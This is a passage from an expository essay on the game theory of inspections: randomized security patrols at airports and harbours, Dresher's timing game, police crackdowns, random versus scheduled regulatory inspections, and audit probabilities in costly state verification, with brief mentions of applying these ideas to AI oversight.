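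This works when any set of items is a possible schedule. But air marshals, the armed officers who travel on US commercial flights, have to fly tours that bring them back to where they started. Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example with one marshal and three flights, where the only possible tours cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The marshal can't cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered, because every tour includes flight 2. The algorithm must therefore choose among tours. For some sets of tours, there may be no mix of schedules that produces the coverage it calculates, though in tests on realistic data even simple methods came close to the intended probabilities.

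Such constraints also limit how large a problem an exact method can solve. According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the best exact solver for air marshals could handle up to 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. A similar method for screening airline passengers could handle 110 flights an hour, half the number that could leave Atlanta. The paper therefore uses approximate methods.

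### Concentrating each draw or spreading the effort

Some inspectors can vary how much effort they spend on each target, not just whether they check it. A navy with a fixed sensing budget could put half of it at each of two sites, or put all of it at one site chosen by a coin flip. Both plans give each site half the budget on average.

Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, compared fixed and random allocations in a model of an underwater vehicle crossing an uncertain current. The defender announces the probabilities but keeps the draw secret, and the vehicle picks the route that reveals the least evidence of its presence. They proved that allocating everything to one randomly chosen site does at least as well as any fixed split with the same average allocation. In a simulation with two sites, the best random allocation guaranteed the defender 2.40 units of evidence, about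 34 percent more than the 1.79 guaranteed by the best fixed split.

The proof depends on the model's assumption that doubling the sensing at a site at least doubles the evidence gathered there. Suppose half the budget at a site detects a passing vehicle 20 percent of the time and the whole budget detects it 60 percent of the time. Splitting the budget evenly between two sites detects the vehicle 20 percent of the time whichever site it passes, while putting the whole budget at a site chosen by coin toss detects it 30 percent of the time. But if half the budget detects the vehicle 40 percent of the time, the even split is better. Cameras with overlapping views have diminishing returns of this kind, so the result doesn't apply to them. Hu and colleagues add that randomizing is not always necessary even in their model, since putting the whole budget at one particular site may be best.

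### Airports, flights, harbours and wildlife

The best-known use of these games began at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR, a program that randomizes police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The aim, according to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, was to leave no pattern for an adversary to exploit. The problem was fairly small, with roughly 800 ways to assign the dogs to terminals.

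The Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009, at first on a limited scale, with a scheduling program called IRIS. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) describes the program's design. US airlines then flew about 27,000 domestic and over 2,000 international flights a day, and the service had too few marshals to cover them all. An and Tambe, two of the developers of these systems, report that the US Coast Guard began using the PROTECT program to plan patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011 and later used it in New York. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated another program, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports.

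These dates show that agencies used the software, but not that it prevented attacks. Few ideas from game theory have such a clear record of use. The developers measured how fast their algorithms run, how large a problem they can solve, and how well the resulting schedules do in simulated games whose payoffs the developers or their clients supplied. Attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that the program works. An airport that would be attacked once every 20 years without the program would still have no attack in about 95 percent of years.

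*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026), which proposes using the same games for AI oversight, states that these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million. The paper cites earlier work for the figure but doesn't explain how anyone calculated it, and one of its authors, Milind Tambe, helped develop the programs for the airport and the air marshals. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much the systems improved security.

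Kim and colleagues also list wildlife and fisheries protection among the uses. Poaching is easier to study than terrorism because it happens often and leaves traces such as snares. Rangers can learn from past patrols where poachers tend to go. But they mostly find snares where they patrol, so a low count may mean an area is safe or nobody has looked there. Evaluators who compare only the number of snares found could mistake better searching for more poaching.

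### Violators who may not be watching

A violator might not know the coverage. Watching takes time, plain-clothes officers are hard to spot, and a few days of observation can mislead. If C has a 0.115 probability of being audited each day, someone who watches for ten days has a 29 percent chance of never seeing a check on it. The inspector then has to choose between the coverage that is best under commitment and the coverage that is best when both sides choose at once.

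*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) proves that in many cases the inspector doesn't have to choose between a commitment strategy and an equilibrium strategy. If any part of a permitted schedule is also a permitted schedule, every coverage that is best under commitment is also an equilibrium coverage when the violator can't observe it. Los Angeles airport meets this condition because each patrol covers a single target. The inspector also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the violator is playing, since any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other.

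Air marshals don't naturally meet the condition. A marshal could in principle fly one leg of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but would have to persuade hijackers that they wouldn't face intervention on that leg.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the inspector's strategy depends on whether it can commit in advance. One patrol guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An inspector that commits in advance divides its time evenly between the pairs. The violator is then indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and, by the tie-breaking rule, attacks 1, which gives the inspector a payoff of 9.5. In the simultaneous game, targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking, so the inspector always guards 1 and 2. The violator then does better by attacking 2, and the inspector's payoff is −2.

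Such cases were very rare in randomly generated games, but they became fairly common when the violator could attack several targets at once. The reassurance therefore applies mainly when the violator can attack only one target.

### Violators who make mistakes

The model also assumes that the violator always picks the best target, however small its advantage. The laboratory evidence is against this, since Rauhut and Junker's thieves often stole even when a theft lost them points on average.

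A **quantal-response model** allows for such mistakes. The violator chooses each target with a probability proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the target's expected payoff. If λ is 0, the violator picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows, the violator's choices approach a best reply. For any λ above 0, targets with higher expected payoffs are more likely to be attacked, but every target has some chance of being attacked. The Coast Guard's PROTECT uses a model of this kind.

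The inspector loses the advantage it got from ties when the violator makes mistakes. With one check and the ORIGAMI coverage, A, B and C are equally attractive, so a quantal-response violator picks each a third of the time, whatever the value of λ. The inspector loses 3.74 on average instead of 2.65. If λ is 1 and the inspector instead checks A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4 and C never, C is clearly the most attractive item, and the violator picks it 72 percent of the time. The inspector then loses about 3.2, compared with 3 against a violator who never makes mistakes.

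An inspector who is unsure of the violator's payoffs has a similar problem, and Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors generally don't know these payoffs exactly. If a caught violator in the example loses 4 instead of 5, A becomes its best target under the ORIGAMI coverage, and the inspector's loss rises from 2.65 to 4.72. With the 0.6 and 0.4 coverage, the violator still prefers C and the inspector still loses 3. This coverage loses 0.35 more in the ideal case but protects against both kinds of error, which fits Korzhyk and colleagues' observation that models of imperfect violators also make coverage more robust to wrong payoffs.

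The inspector can instead list several types of violator, each with its own payoffs and probability, and find the coverage that does best on average. Korzhyk and colleagues warn that the known exact methods are practical only for small security games. The inspector must also estimate the probability of each type, and past attacks provide little data.

### When the draw leaks

Even perfect coverage can fail if the violator sees part of the day's schedule. In the comb-sampling example, the inspector never checks B and C on the same day, so a violator who sees a check on B knows that C will not be checked.

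Xu and colleagues study a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. If the violator strikes target 1 or 2, the inspector gets 1 when a guard is there and −2 otherwise. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. If the violator can't see where the guards are, the inspector does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an average payoff of 0. Xu and colleagues then suppose that the violator can see whether target 1 has a guard.

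| Schedule | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Inspector's average payoff with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| Mix over all six pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −8/9 |
| Always guard 1, and draw the other target | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

Guarding targets in fixed pairs is the worst of these, because a violator who observes one target learns the whole schedule. Mixing over all six pairs reveals less while keeping the same coverage. The best schedule also changes the coverage by always guarding target 1, so the violator learns nothing by looking there.

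Finding the best schedule under leakage is computationally hard in general, although finding the best coverage without leakage is easy. Xu and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where only a few known targets can leak. If any target might leak, they suggest shuffling the targets before each comb-sampling draw. This keeps the same coverage but allows far more combinations of targets, and it did almost as well as the best schedule in their simulated games.

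In tests with payoffs from Los Angeles airport, leakage from a single target considerably reduced the inspector's payoff even under the best schedule, though the loss was only about 65 percent of that under ordinary comb sampling. Better randomization can therefore prevent only part of the loss. Preventing the rest depends on keeping the schedule secret until the patrols set out and making them hard to observe afterwards.

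## Timing checks at random or on a schedule

An inspector who spreads checks over time cannot easily avoid giving away information, because the violator usually knows when an inspection has taken place. A plant that has just had its only inspection of the year can count on being left alone until January. The inspector has to decide when to use each check while the violator keeps track of how many are left.

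### Dresher's counting game

In a 1962 memorandum, Dresher solved this problem for an inspector with *m* inspections to use over *n* periods. The violator can break the rule at most once, in any period, and always knows how many inspections remain. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the same period. The game is zero-sum, and the inspector gets 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it, and 0 if the violator complies throughout.

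Let V(*n*, *m*) be the value of the game to the inspector. If no inspections are left, the violator can safely break the rule, so V(*n*, 0) = −1. If there are enough inspections for every remaining period, the violator complies, so the value is 0. In between, the first period can go four ways:

| | Violator complies | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | 1 |
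| **Inspector does not inspect** | V(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

Take two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses it at once on a compliant violator, the second period is unguarded and the inspector ends up with −1. If the inspector waits and the violator complies, the second period is certain to be guarded and the result is 0. Say the inspector inspects first with probability *p*. Complying in the first period then gives the inspector −*p* on average, and violating gives *p* − (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

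−*p* = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = 1/3

and the value is −1/3. A coin toss between the two periods looks fairer but does worse. The violator would wait for the first period to pass, violate safely if the inspection had gone, and comply otherwise, which costs the inspector 1/2 on average.

With three periods and one inspection, an uneventful first period leads to the game just solved, which is worth −1/3. The condition becomes

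−*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = 1/4

and the value is −1/2. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector uses it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third for certain. Seen from the start, the three periods have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets twice as much as the others because an early inspection tells the violator that the coast is clear, and an inspection in the last period comes too late to tell it anything useful.

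Dresher also found a general formula. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, and S(*n*, *m*) for the sum C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*). Then

V(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*)/S(*n*, *m*)

With one inspection, this gives −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3 for two periods and −2/(1 + 3) = −1/2 for three, as before. For three inspections over twelve months, it gives −165/299, or about −0.55. An inspector who announced the three months in advance would get −1.

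Dresher did not work out the inspection probabilities, but von Stengel gives the probability of inspecting in the first period as S(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/S(*n*, *m*). In the twelve-month case that is 67/299, or 0.22, slightly less than the 0.25 an even spread would give.

Part of the inspector's loss comes from having a fixed number of inspections that can run out. If the inspector instead makes a fresh draw in each of two periods, inspecting with probability 1/2, it still makes one inspection on average. But the first draw can't be used to predict the second, and the inspector is as likely to catch a violation as to miss it. The value rises from −1/3 to 0. Over three periods, with a probability of 1/3 in each, it rises from −1/2 to −1/3. The drawback is an uncertain workload. In the two-period case, the inspector has a 1/4 chance of having to inspect twice. An agency with hundreds of sites would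 hardly notice, because the draws average out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomization device, instead of a fixed number.

### Several violations and the effect of commitment

Von Stengel's game allows the violator up to *k* violations, with a different reward for each. For example, a state might steal nuclear material in small amounts, with the last theft completing a bomb. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends and the violator incurs a penalty of *b* times the reward it was trying for, but it keeps what it gained from earlier violations. Dresher's game is the case where *k* = 1 and *b* = 1.

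With *b* = 1 and rewards of R₁ for the first successful violation, R₂ for the next and so on, the inspector's expected loss is

[R₁C(*n* − 1, *m*) + R₂C(*n* − 2, *m*) + …]/S(*n*, *m*)

With three periods and one inspection, the inspector loses 3/4 if the violator can steal twice for a reward of 1 each time, compared with 1/2 if the violator can steal only once. If the second theft completes a bomb and is worth 10, the loss is (2 + 10)/4 = 3.

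The inspection probabilities stay at 1/4, 1/3 and 1 in all of these cases. They depend on *b* and the remaining periods and inspections, but not on how many violations the violator intends or what each is worth. This is useful because an inspector who skips a period normally can't tell whether anything happened in it. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, as von Stengel proves. If the small theft and the one that completed the bomb carried the same fine, the right probability would depend on which was coming next, and the inspector wouldn't know.

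With a heavier penalty, the inspector tends to inspect later. If *b* is 9 instead of 1, the probabilities of inspecting in each of three periods become 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12, and the loss from a single theft falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If *b* is 0, so that an inspection ends the violations but carries no further penalty, every choice of periods is equally likely.

In this game, commitment prevents violations for as long as any inspections remain. Suppose the inspector's loss from a violation it catches is half its loss from one it misses, because the inspection regime has failed to deter. With three periods, one inspection, one possible theft and *b* = 1, von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an expected loss of 0.8 without commitment and 0.5 with it. The loss of 0.5 is the chance that the inspection falls in one of the first two periods. The violator then steals in a later period, when no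 inspections remain, so an announced rule in this game delays violations without fully preventing them.

### When the budget can't deter everyone

The violator in Dresher's model can move the violation to any period that looks safe, so every predictable gap in inspections hurts the inspector. Many people who might break a rule can't change their timing so easily. A commuter, for example, has one road to work and drives it at the same hour each day. With violators like this, a predictable gap may be worth accepting.

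Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers as a metaphor for exams. Suppose drivers on each of 100 roads slow down only if the audit probability reaches the deterrence threshold of 0.2, and the police have enough patrols for an average of 0.1. If they spread the patrols evenly and keep the locations secret, every driver faces a probability of 0.1 and speeds. If they concentrate the same patrols on 50 roads and announce which ones, drivers on those roads face a probability of 0.2 and slow down.

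With a budget of 0.2, the police should instead keep their patrols secret. Secret patrols across all 100 roads deter everyone, while announcing 50 roads at 0.4 would leave the other 50 unpatrolled without improving deterrence on the first 50. The choice therefore depends on whether the budget, spread evenly, reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, the police should announce which roads are risky but still choose at random each day where to patrol among them, so that they reveal as little as possible.

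In the exam version, students who find learning hard will study a topic only if it is likely enough to come up. Lazear concludes that the school should tell these students exactly what the test covers. They will then learn only the announced topics, which is the usual complaint about teaching to the test, but with a vague syllabus they might learn nothing. The school need not tell students who learn easily what is on the test, since even a small chance of a question on each topic is enough to make them study everything.

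An inspector can do better by concentrating inspections on one agent than by splitting them evenly, even when the agents are identical. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) gives an example with two such agents. Raising one agent's inspection probability 0.1 above a minimum level is worth more than 3 to the inspector, while raising both by 0.05 is worth less than 1.3 per agent, so the inspector gains more by giving the whole extra 0.1 to one agent. The paper also identifies a danger in uneven inspection. The best plan may leave out agents who cost more to inspect, so an agent who can make inspections expensive might escape them and also be paid more.

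### The crackdown model

Real drivers don't all have the same threshold. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) allows people to differ in what they gain from a crime, and the police can't observe these differences. The paper defines a crackdown as heavier policing of an arbitrary group whose members know about it beforehand and are no more inclined to crime than anyone else.

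Their opening example has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a one-half chance of being checked, which deters nobody, so 50 people commit crimes. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If the police check only the brown-eyed people, only the 25 tempted people with blue eyes commit crimes. The crime rate falls from 50 to 25 percent with no extra checks, even though everyone knows their true odds of being checked.

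Criminologists have sometimes given an older explanation, in which a crackdown is a bluff, a show of force that leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have gone. A bluff becomes less effective with repeated use. In the model of Eeckhout and colleagues, a crackdown works even though people always know the true audit probability for their own group.

Whether a crackdown is worthwhile depends on how crime responds to each increase in the audit probability. Suppose drivers respond like this:

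| Audit probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who speed | 90% | 80% | 30% | 25% |

Raising the level of policing from 0.1 to 0.2 deters five times as many drivers as raising it from 0 to 0.1. If the average level is 0.1, policing all roads equally leaves 80 percent of drivers speeding, while policing half the roads at 0.2 and the rest not at all leaves an average of 60 percent speeding. If the average level is 0.2, policing all roads equally leaves only 30 percent speeding, and any uneven split does worse because raising the level above 0.2 deters few additional drivers.

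In general, spreading policing evenly is best when each increase deters fewer people than the one before, and a crackdown is best when each increase deters more. If people who gain more from the crime are always rarer than people who gain less, spreading policing evenly is best at every budget. Otherwise, a crackdown does better for at least one budget. Eeckhout and colleagues also prove that the police typically need no more than two levels of policing, however complicated the distribution of gains.

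Increasing or diminishing returns also decided whether a navy should concentrate its sensing at one random site or split it between two. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reports that Avenhaus and Kilgour found the same rule for an inspector who divides effort between two parties. Like any other mixed strategy, the inspector's random choice works without the parties knowing the draw, whereas a crackdown affects only people who have heard of it.

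Crackdowns also let the police estimate what a larger budget would achieve. If the budget grows slightly, the best response is to keep both levels of policing the same and enlarge the crackdown group. In the speeding example, raising the average level of policing from 0.1 to 0.12 means cracking down on 60 percent of the roads instead of 50, which lowers speeding from 60 to 54 percent. The police can predict this drop by comparing speeding rates in the two groups they already have.

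Eeckhout and colleagues applied the model to speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, using data on all radar controls there from 2000 to 2003, both announced and unannounced. The controls covered 6.5 million passing cars and led to 206,146 tickets. The police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically over sections of road. Each announcement gave a section of 30 to 40 kilometres and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the radar machine's position. Monitoring lasted three hours on average. On announced days the police kept their other machine in reserve for a possible unannounced control elsewhere.

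The Belgian police could issue only a limited number of tickets, because processing them was the main cost. This limit strengthens the case for crackdowns. Drivers who are heavily monitored mostly obey, and those who speed most are rarely monitored, so the police write fewer tickets than they would if they spread monitoring evenly. A crackdown can therefore be the best plan under a limit on tickets, even where a limit on staff time would favour spreading monitoring evenly.

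The argument assumes that people can't easily move between groups. This holds for the citizens in the example, who are grouped by eye colour, but drivers may know another road. If every speeder on the 50 announced roads could switch to the other 50 without inconvenience, the announcement would only move the speeding. The model is therefore a poor guide to smuggling or terrorism, where one unguarded route may be all the violator needs. Applying it would also require the police to treat identical people differently on purpose, though rotating the controls, as in Flanders, at least shares the burden over time.

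### Inspecting to motivate and inspecting to learn

The models of roads and crackdowns cover where to concentrate checks, but not how long an inspector should wait between visits to the same firm. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator who inspects both to keep the firm working to maintain quality and to learn what that quality is. Quality is either high or low and changes at random, but more effort makes high quality more likely. There are no fines, but an inspection makes the current quality public and the firm's profits depend on its reputation, so the firm wants its quality to be high when the inspector comes. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to exert full effort at all times.

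Effort today pays off only at the next inspection, and only if the improvement lasts until then. Let *t* be the time until the next inspection, *r* the discount rate, λ the rate at which quality changes and *k* the cost of effort. Varas and colleagues show that the firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(*r* + λ)*t*) ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ

The left side is the weight the firm gives to the next inspection. This weight is 1 if the inspection is immediate and falls toward 0 the further off the inspection is.

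Suppose *r* is 0.05 a year, λ is 0.95 and *k* is 0.475. The weight is then e^(−*t*), and it must never fall below 0.5. With a fixed schedule, the weight is lowest just after an inspection, so the gap between inspections can't exceed 0.69 years (a little over eight months). Just before each inspection the weight is close to 1, twice what is needed, and the excess is wasted. If inspections instead arrive at random at a constant rate of once a year, the average weight is always exactly 0.5, no matter how recent the last inspection was. The regulator therefore needs only one inspection a year on average to get the same effort as with about 1.44 scheduled ones. Stretching the fixed gap to a year would save as much money, but the firm would slacken after each visit. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, reports that US nursing homes do this.

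Now suppose the firm would make full effort anyway, and the regulator inspects only to make better decisions, such as which school to recommend to parents. Just after an inspection there is nothing left to learn, but the value of checking again rises with time because quality may have changed. Under the value-of-information rule, the regulator inspects again once that value reaches the cost of a check. This takes the same time after every inspection with the same result, so the best policy is a fixed schedule. Random timing would sometimes send inspectors back within days to confirm what they already knew. The schedule's predictability does no harm here because nobody is trying to exploit it.

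When both reasons matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a fixed period. It then either inspects immediately, with some probability, or lets the next inspection arrive at random at a constant rate. With the numbers above and a quiet period of six months, the regulator would inspect 65 percent of firms as soon as the six months ended. It would put the other 35 percent in a pool and draw from it at random so that each firm waited a further year on average. A regulator with many firms would need only a list of firms in their quiet period and a list of firms in the pool.

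In the extreme cases, the best schedule is either purely fixed or purely random. Fixed dates are enough when inspections are cheap, because a regulator that inspects for information will visit so often that the firm always has reason to make an effort. Random timing is better when inspections or effort are expensive. Restaurant hygiene inspections in the United States are typically random. Varas and colleagues contrast them with aircraft maintenance, where some checks are due every 400 to 600 flight hours and finding a hazard matters more than encouraging effort.

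This seems to contradict Lazear, who, according to Varas and colleagues, favors predictable monitoring when monitoring is very costly and random monitoring otherwise. But Lazear's police have a fixed budget that may be too small to deter everyone, and they get as much compliance as they can from it, whereas the regulator here insists on full effort and pays for as many inspections as that takes. An agency that can't secure full compliance at any affordable inspection rate is in Lazear's position, and random timing will only make its deterrence equally weak at all times.

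### Evidence that lasts

A hygiene inspection shows only how clean a restaurant's kitchen is that day, while other inspections, such as an audit of a company's accounts, can uncover what happened earlier. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle assume that an inspection reveals whether an agent has shirked at any time since the project began, and that the inspector ends the project if the agent has. The project can also end in a breakthrough, which is more likely when the agent works, or in a breakdown, which is more likely when the agent shirks.

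Checks on fixed dates are cheapest when work mainly produces breakthroughs, and checks on random dates are cheapest when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Two examples show why. Both assume that each side discounts the future at a rate of 1 a year, which can include the chance that the project ends for unrelated reasons.

A researcher receives 1 a year until the project ends with a breakthrough. Breakthroughs come only from working, at a rate of 1 a year, so the researcher is tempted to shirk and let the project drag on. A guard at a nuclear plant gains 1 a year by working and 4 by shirking, but shirking leads to disaster at a rate of 1 a year, and a disaster ends the job. The table gives the least frequent inspections that keep each of them working, with the regulated firm for comparison. Cost is the expected number of inspections, with later ones discounted.

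| | Fixed gap | Cost | Random rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm | 0.69 years | 28.4 | 1 a year | 20 |
| Researcher | 0.69 years | 0.33 | 1 a year | 0.50 |
| Guard | 0.35 years | 2.41 | 2 a year | 2.00 |

The firm and the researcher need the same inspections, but random timing costs the inspector less than fixed dates for the firm and more for the researcher. The researcher no longer needs to be inspected after making the breakthrough. A researcher who works hard has a 50 percent chance of making it by the first fixed date, while one who shirks will not have made it and is more likely to be inspected. Inspections on fixed dates therefore fall mostly on shirkers, the people they are meant to deter. Random timing includes some very early inspections, which the inspector nearly always has to pay for because the researcher is unlikely to have made the breakthrough by then.

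With the guard, by contrast, early inspections are more useful than late ones. A guard who shirks may well have caused a disaster before a late inspection comes, so that inspection is a weak threat, yet the inspector still has to pay for it if the guard has been honest. But the inspector can't bunch inspections at the start, because a guard who got through the early weeks would know that the risk of being inspected had passed. To deter shirking throughout, the inspector has to visit at random times and at a constant rate.

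Ball and Knoepfle show that if the agent's conduct doesn't affect how long the project lasts, fixed and random inspection dates cost the same. They conclude that random timing had an advantage in earlier models because those models assume that inspections reveal the agent's present state, or a state in which traces of old failings fade. If evidence of shirking is permanent, shirking just after an inspection is no safer than just before the next one, since the next inspection will reveal it either way.

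Most records are less reliable than this. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after a clean one will rarely find anything new, so there is reason to space inspections apart. Even then, fixed dates remain best for some jobs that mainly involve preventing breakdowns. If shirking makes a breakdown much more likely, the best plan is a period without inspections, then a chance of an inspection at a set moment, then inspections at a constant random rate. Varas and colleagues arrive at the same pattern for a different reason, since the inspector in the model described here gets nothing from the information itself.

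If evidence disappears quickly once the agent goes back to work, random timing is best again. Ball and Knoepfle compare this to cramming for an exam, which helps only if the student knows the date. Dresher's game is an extreme case, because a violation leaves no trace after the period in which it happens. If the traces lasted, one announced inspection at the end of the year would find every violation, though perhaps too late to undo the harm. An inspector who can require tamper-proof records may therefore gain more from them than from randomizing inspection dates better.

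### Fixed dates with reports in between

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an agent who can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts and can voluntarily disclose the lapse. The inspector can verify compliance only through costly inspections. In the equilibrium that is best for the inspector, inspections at regular, predictable intervals achieve the highest possible compliance. An agent who reports being in compliance pays no fine unless an inspection shows the report to be false, in which case the fine is the largest possible. The inspections deter false reports, so the inspector can rely on the reports to learn of lapses between visits.

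The models leave out some practical advantages of scheduled checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways of timing outside reviews of AI developers, and notes that periodic reviews are easier to plan and staff, can reuse the same access and security arrangements, and let evaluators compare results over time. It also considers unannounced spot checks at random times, and reviews triggered by a material change in risk. Triggered reviews depend on the developer to notify the evaluators of the change, and the two may disagree about whether it warrants a review.

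## Audits triggered by reports and risk scores

A tax office reads a return before deciding whether to audit it, an insurer reads the claim, and a security team reads the alert. These reports give the inspector information, but the violator can shape them. A taxpayer who knows that large deductions attract audits can claim smaller ones. The inspector therefore has to set an audit probability for each possible report, knowing that violators will choose their reports with those probabilities in mind.

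### A predictable rule that is hard to exploit

Economists use the term **costly state verification** for problems in which one side knows the true state of affairs and the other can verify it only at a cost. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) applies the idea to a firm whose investors can't see its profits without an audit. The firm and its investors agree in advance which profits will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

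Without an audit, the firm will pay as little as it can, so the agreed payment must be the same for every unaudited profit. For the firm to ask for an audit, its payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that amount. Townsend proved that, under certain assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best fixed rule is to audit whenever profit falls below a cutoff.

Suppose a firm's profit can be anything from 0 to 100, and it owes investors 40. If it pays the 40, the investors don't audit it. If it says it can't pay, they audit it and take whatever profit they find. This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since the insurer examines only losses above the deductible.

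The firm can predict every audit but can't exploit them. If it makes 70 and claims it can't pay, it will certainly be audited, and it can avoid that only by paying the full 40. Always checking A failed because it left B unguarded, but here every report that would save the firm money triggers an audit.

### Why random audits cost less

The fixed rule audits more than it needs to. Suppose the firm makes either 100 or 20, and owes 60 after a good year and 20 after a bad one. If it has a good year and reports truthfully, it keeps 40. If it reports a bad year instead, it keeps 80 when there is no audit and loses everything when there is one. With an audit probability of *q*, it keeps 80(1 − *q*) on average by lying, which is no more than 40 once *q* reaches 0.5. The investors can therefore toss a coin to decide whether to audit each report of a bad year, which halves their audit costs.

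Townsend made this argument in the same paper and called it a major criticism of the fixed rule. A firm's owner who dislikes risk needs even less auditing. If the prospect of losing everything is bad enough, the audit probability can be close to zero.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out how a tax collector can audit efficiently without knowing how much each person owns. For each level of reported wealth, the collector sets a tax, an audit probability and an amount to take instead of the tax if an audit confirms the report. Anyone caught lying loses everything they own, which is the most the collector can take.

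In their example, half the population owns 1, a quarter owns 2 and a quarter owns 3. An audit costs 1. The scheme that raises the most money after audit costs is as follows:

| Reported wealth | Tax if there is no audit | Audit probability | Tax if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | no audits |

Someone who owns 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. Claiming to own 2 leaves them with 1 if there is no audit, for an average of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Claiming to own 1 leaves them with 2 if there is no audit, for an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Neither lie is better than the truth. The collector nets 1.10 per person, compared with at most 1.00 if each possible report were either always audited or never audited.

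Border and Sobel prove that audit probabilities fall as reported wealth rises in every efficient scheme, and that the highest report never leads to an audit. Low reports attract audits because people gain by understating what they own, though this may look harsh on the poor. A collector can also compare people within the same occupation or district and audit those who report little for their group.

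The refund for people who own 2 is more surprising. The collector wants to raise a certain average amount from them, and can collect it from those it audits, those it doesn't, or both. Liars escape only if they aren't audited, so the collector deters lying best by collecting the whole amount from those it doesn't audit. As a result, honest people are never worse off for being audited, and some are better off.

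This requires the collector to keep an expensive promise to audit. Since everyone reports truthfully, audits uncover no evasion, cost 1 each and sometimes lead to a refund. Auditors paid according to the evasion they uncovered would have no reason to do this work. Border and Sobel prove that if taxpayers believe only that the collector will take everything they own after an audit, some scheme without randomness raises as much money as any other.

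They also had to rule out payments from the collector to the taxpayer. Without that limit, the collector in the example could keep raising the reward for honesty while lowering the probability of paying it. Its net revenue would approach 1.125 but never reach it, so there would be no best scheme.

### Making false reports equally unattractive

With claims for benefits, credit or tax relief, a higher report brings the claimant more money. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a general method for setting audit probabilities in such cases. A false report is worth its payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. If the inspector wants a false report to be worth exactly *u* to the violator, the audit probability must be

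*q* = (payment − *u*)/penalty

Suppose a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. People entitled to the low payment get 1 by telling the truth. A false high claim is also worth 1 on average if the inspector sets the inspection probability at *q* = (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. At any higher probability, these people do better to tell the truth.

This is the deterrence threshold again. Here, someone who makes a false claim gains 1 if nobody checks it and loses 3 if an audit catches it.

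If a third claim pays 3 and carries a penalty of 5, its audit probability has to be (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. If the inspector audited only this top claim, people entitled to 1 would claim 2 instead. As with coverage over many targets, the probabilities have to rise together so that no false claim is better than the others.

### Why there may be no exact optimum

To choose among audit probabilities, the inspector also needs to know what each outcome is worth. In the example with two claims, Das and colleagues suppose that half the applicants are entitled to the low payment and half to the high one, and that an audit costs 1. Before subtracting payments and audit costs, the inspector gains 3 from correctly serving an applicant with a low claim and 4 from correctly serving one with a high claim. Paying a false high claim is worth nothing.

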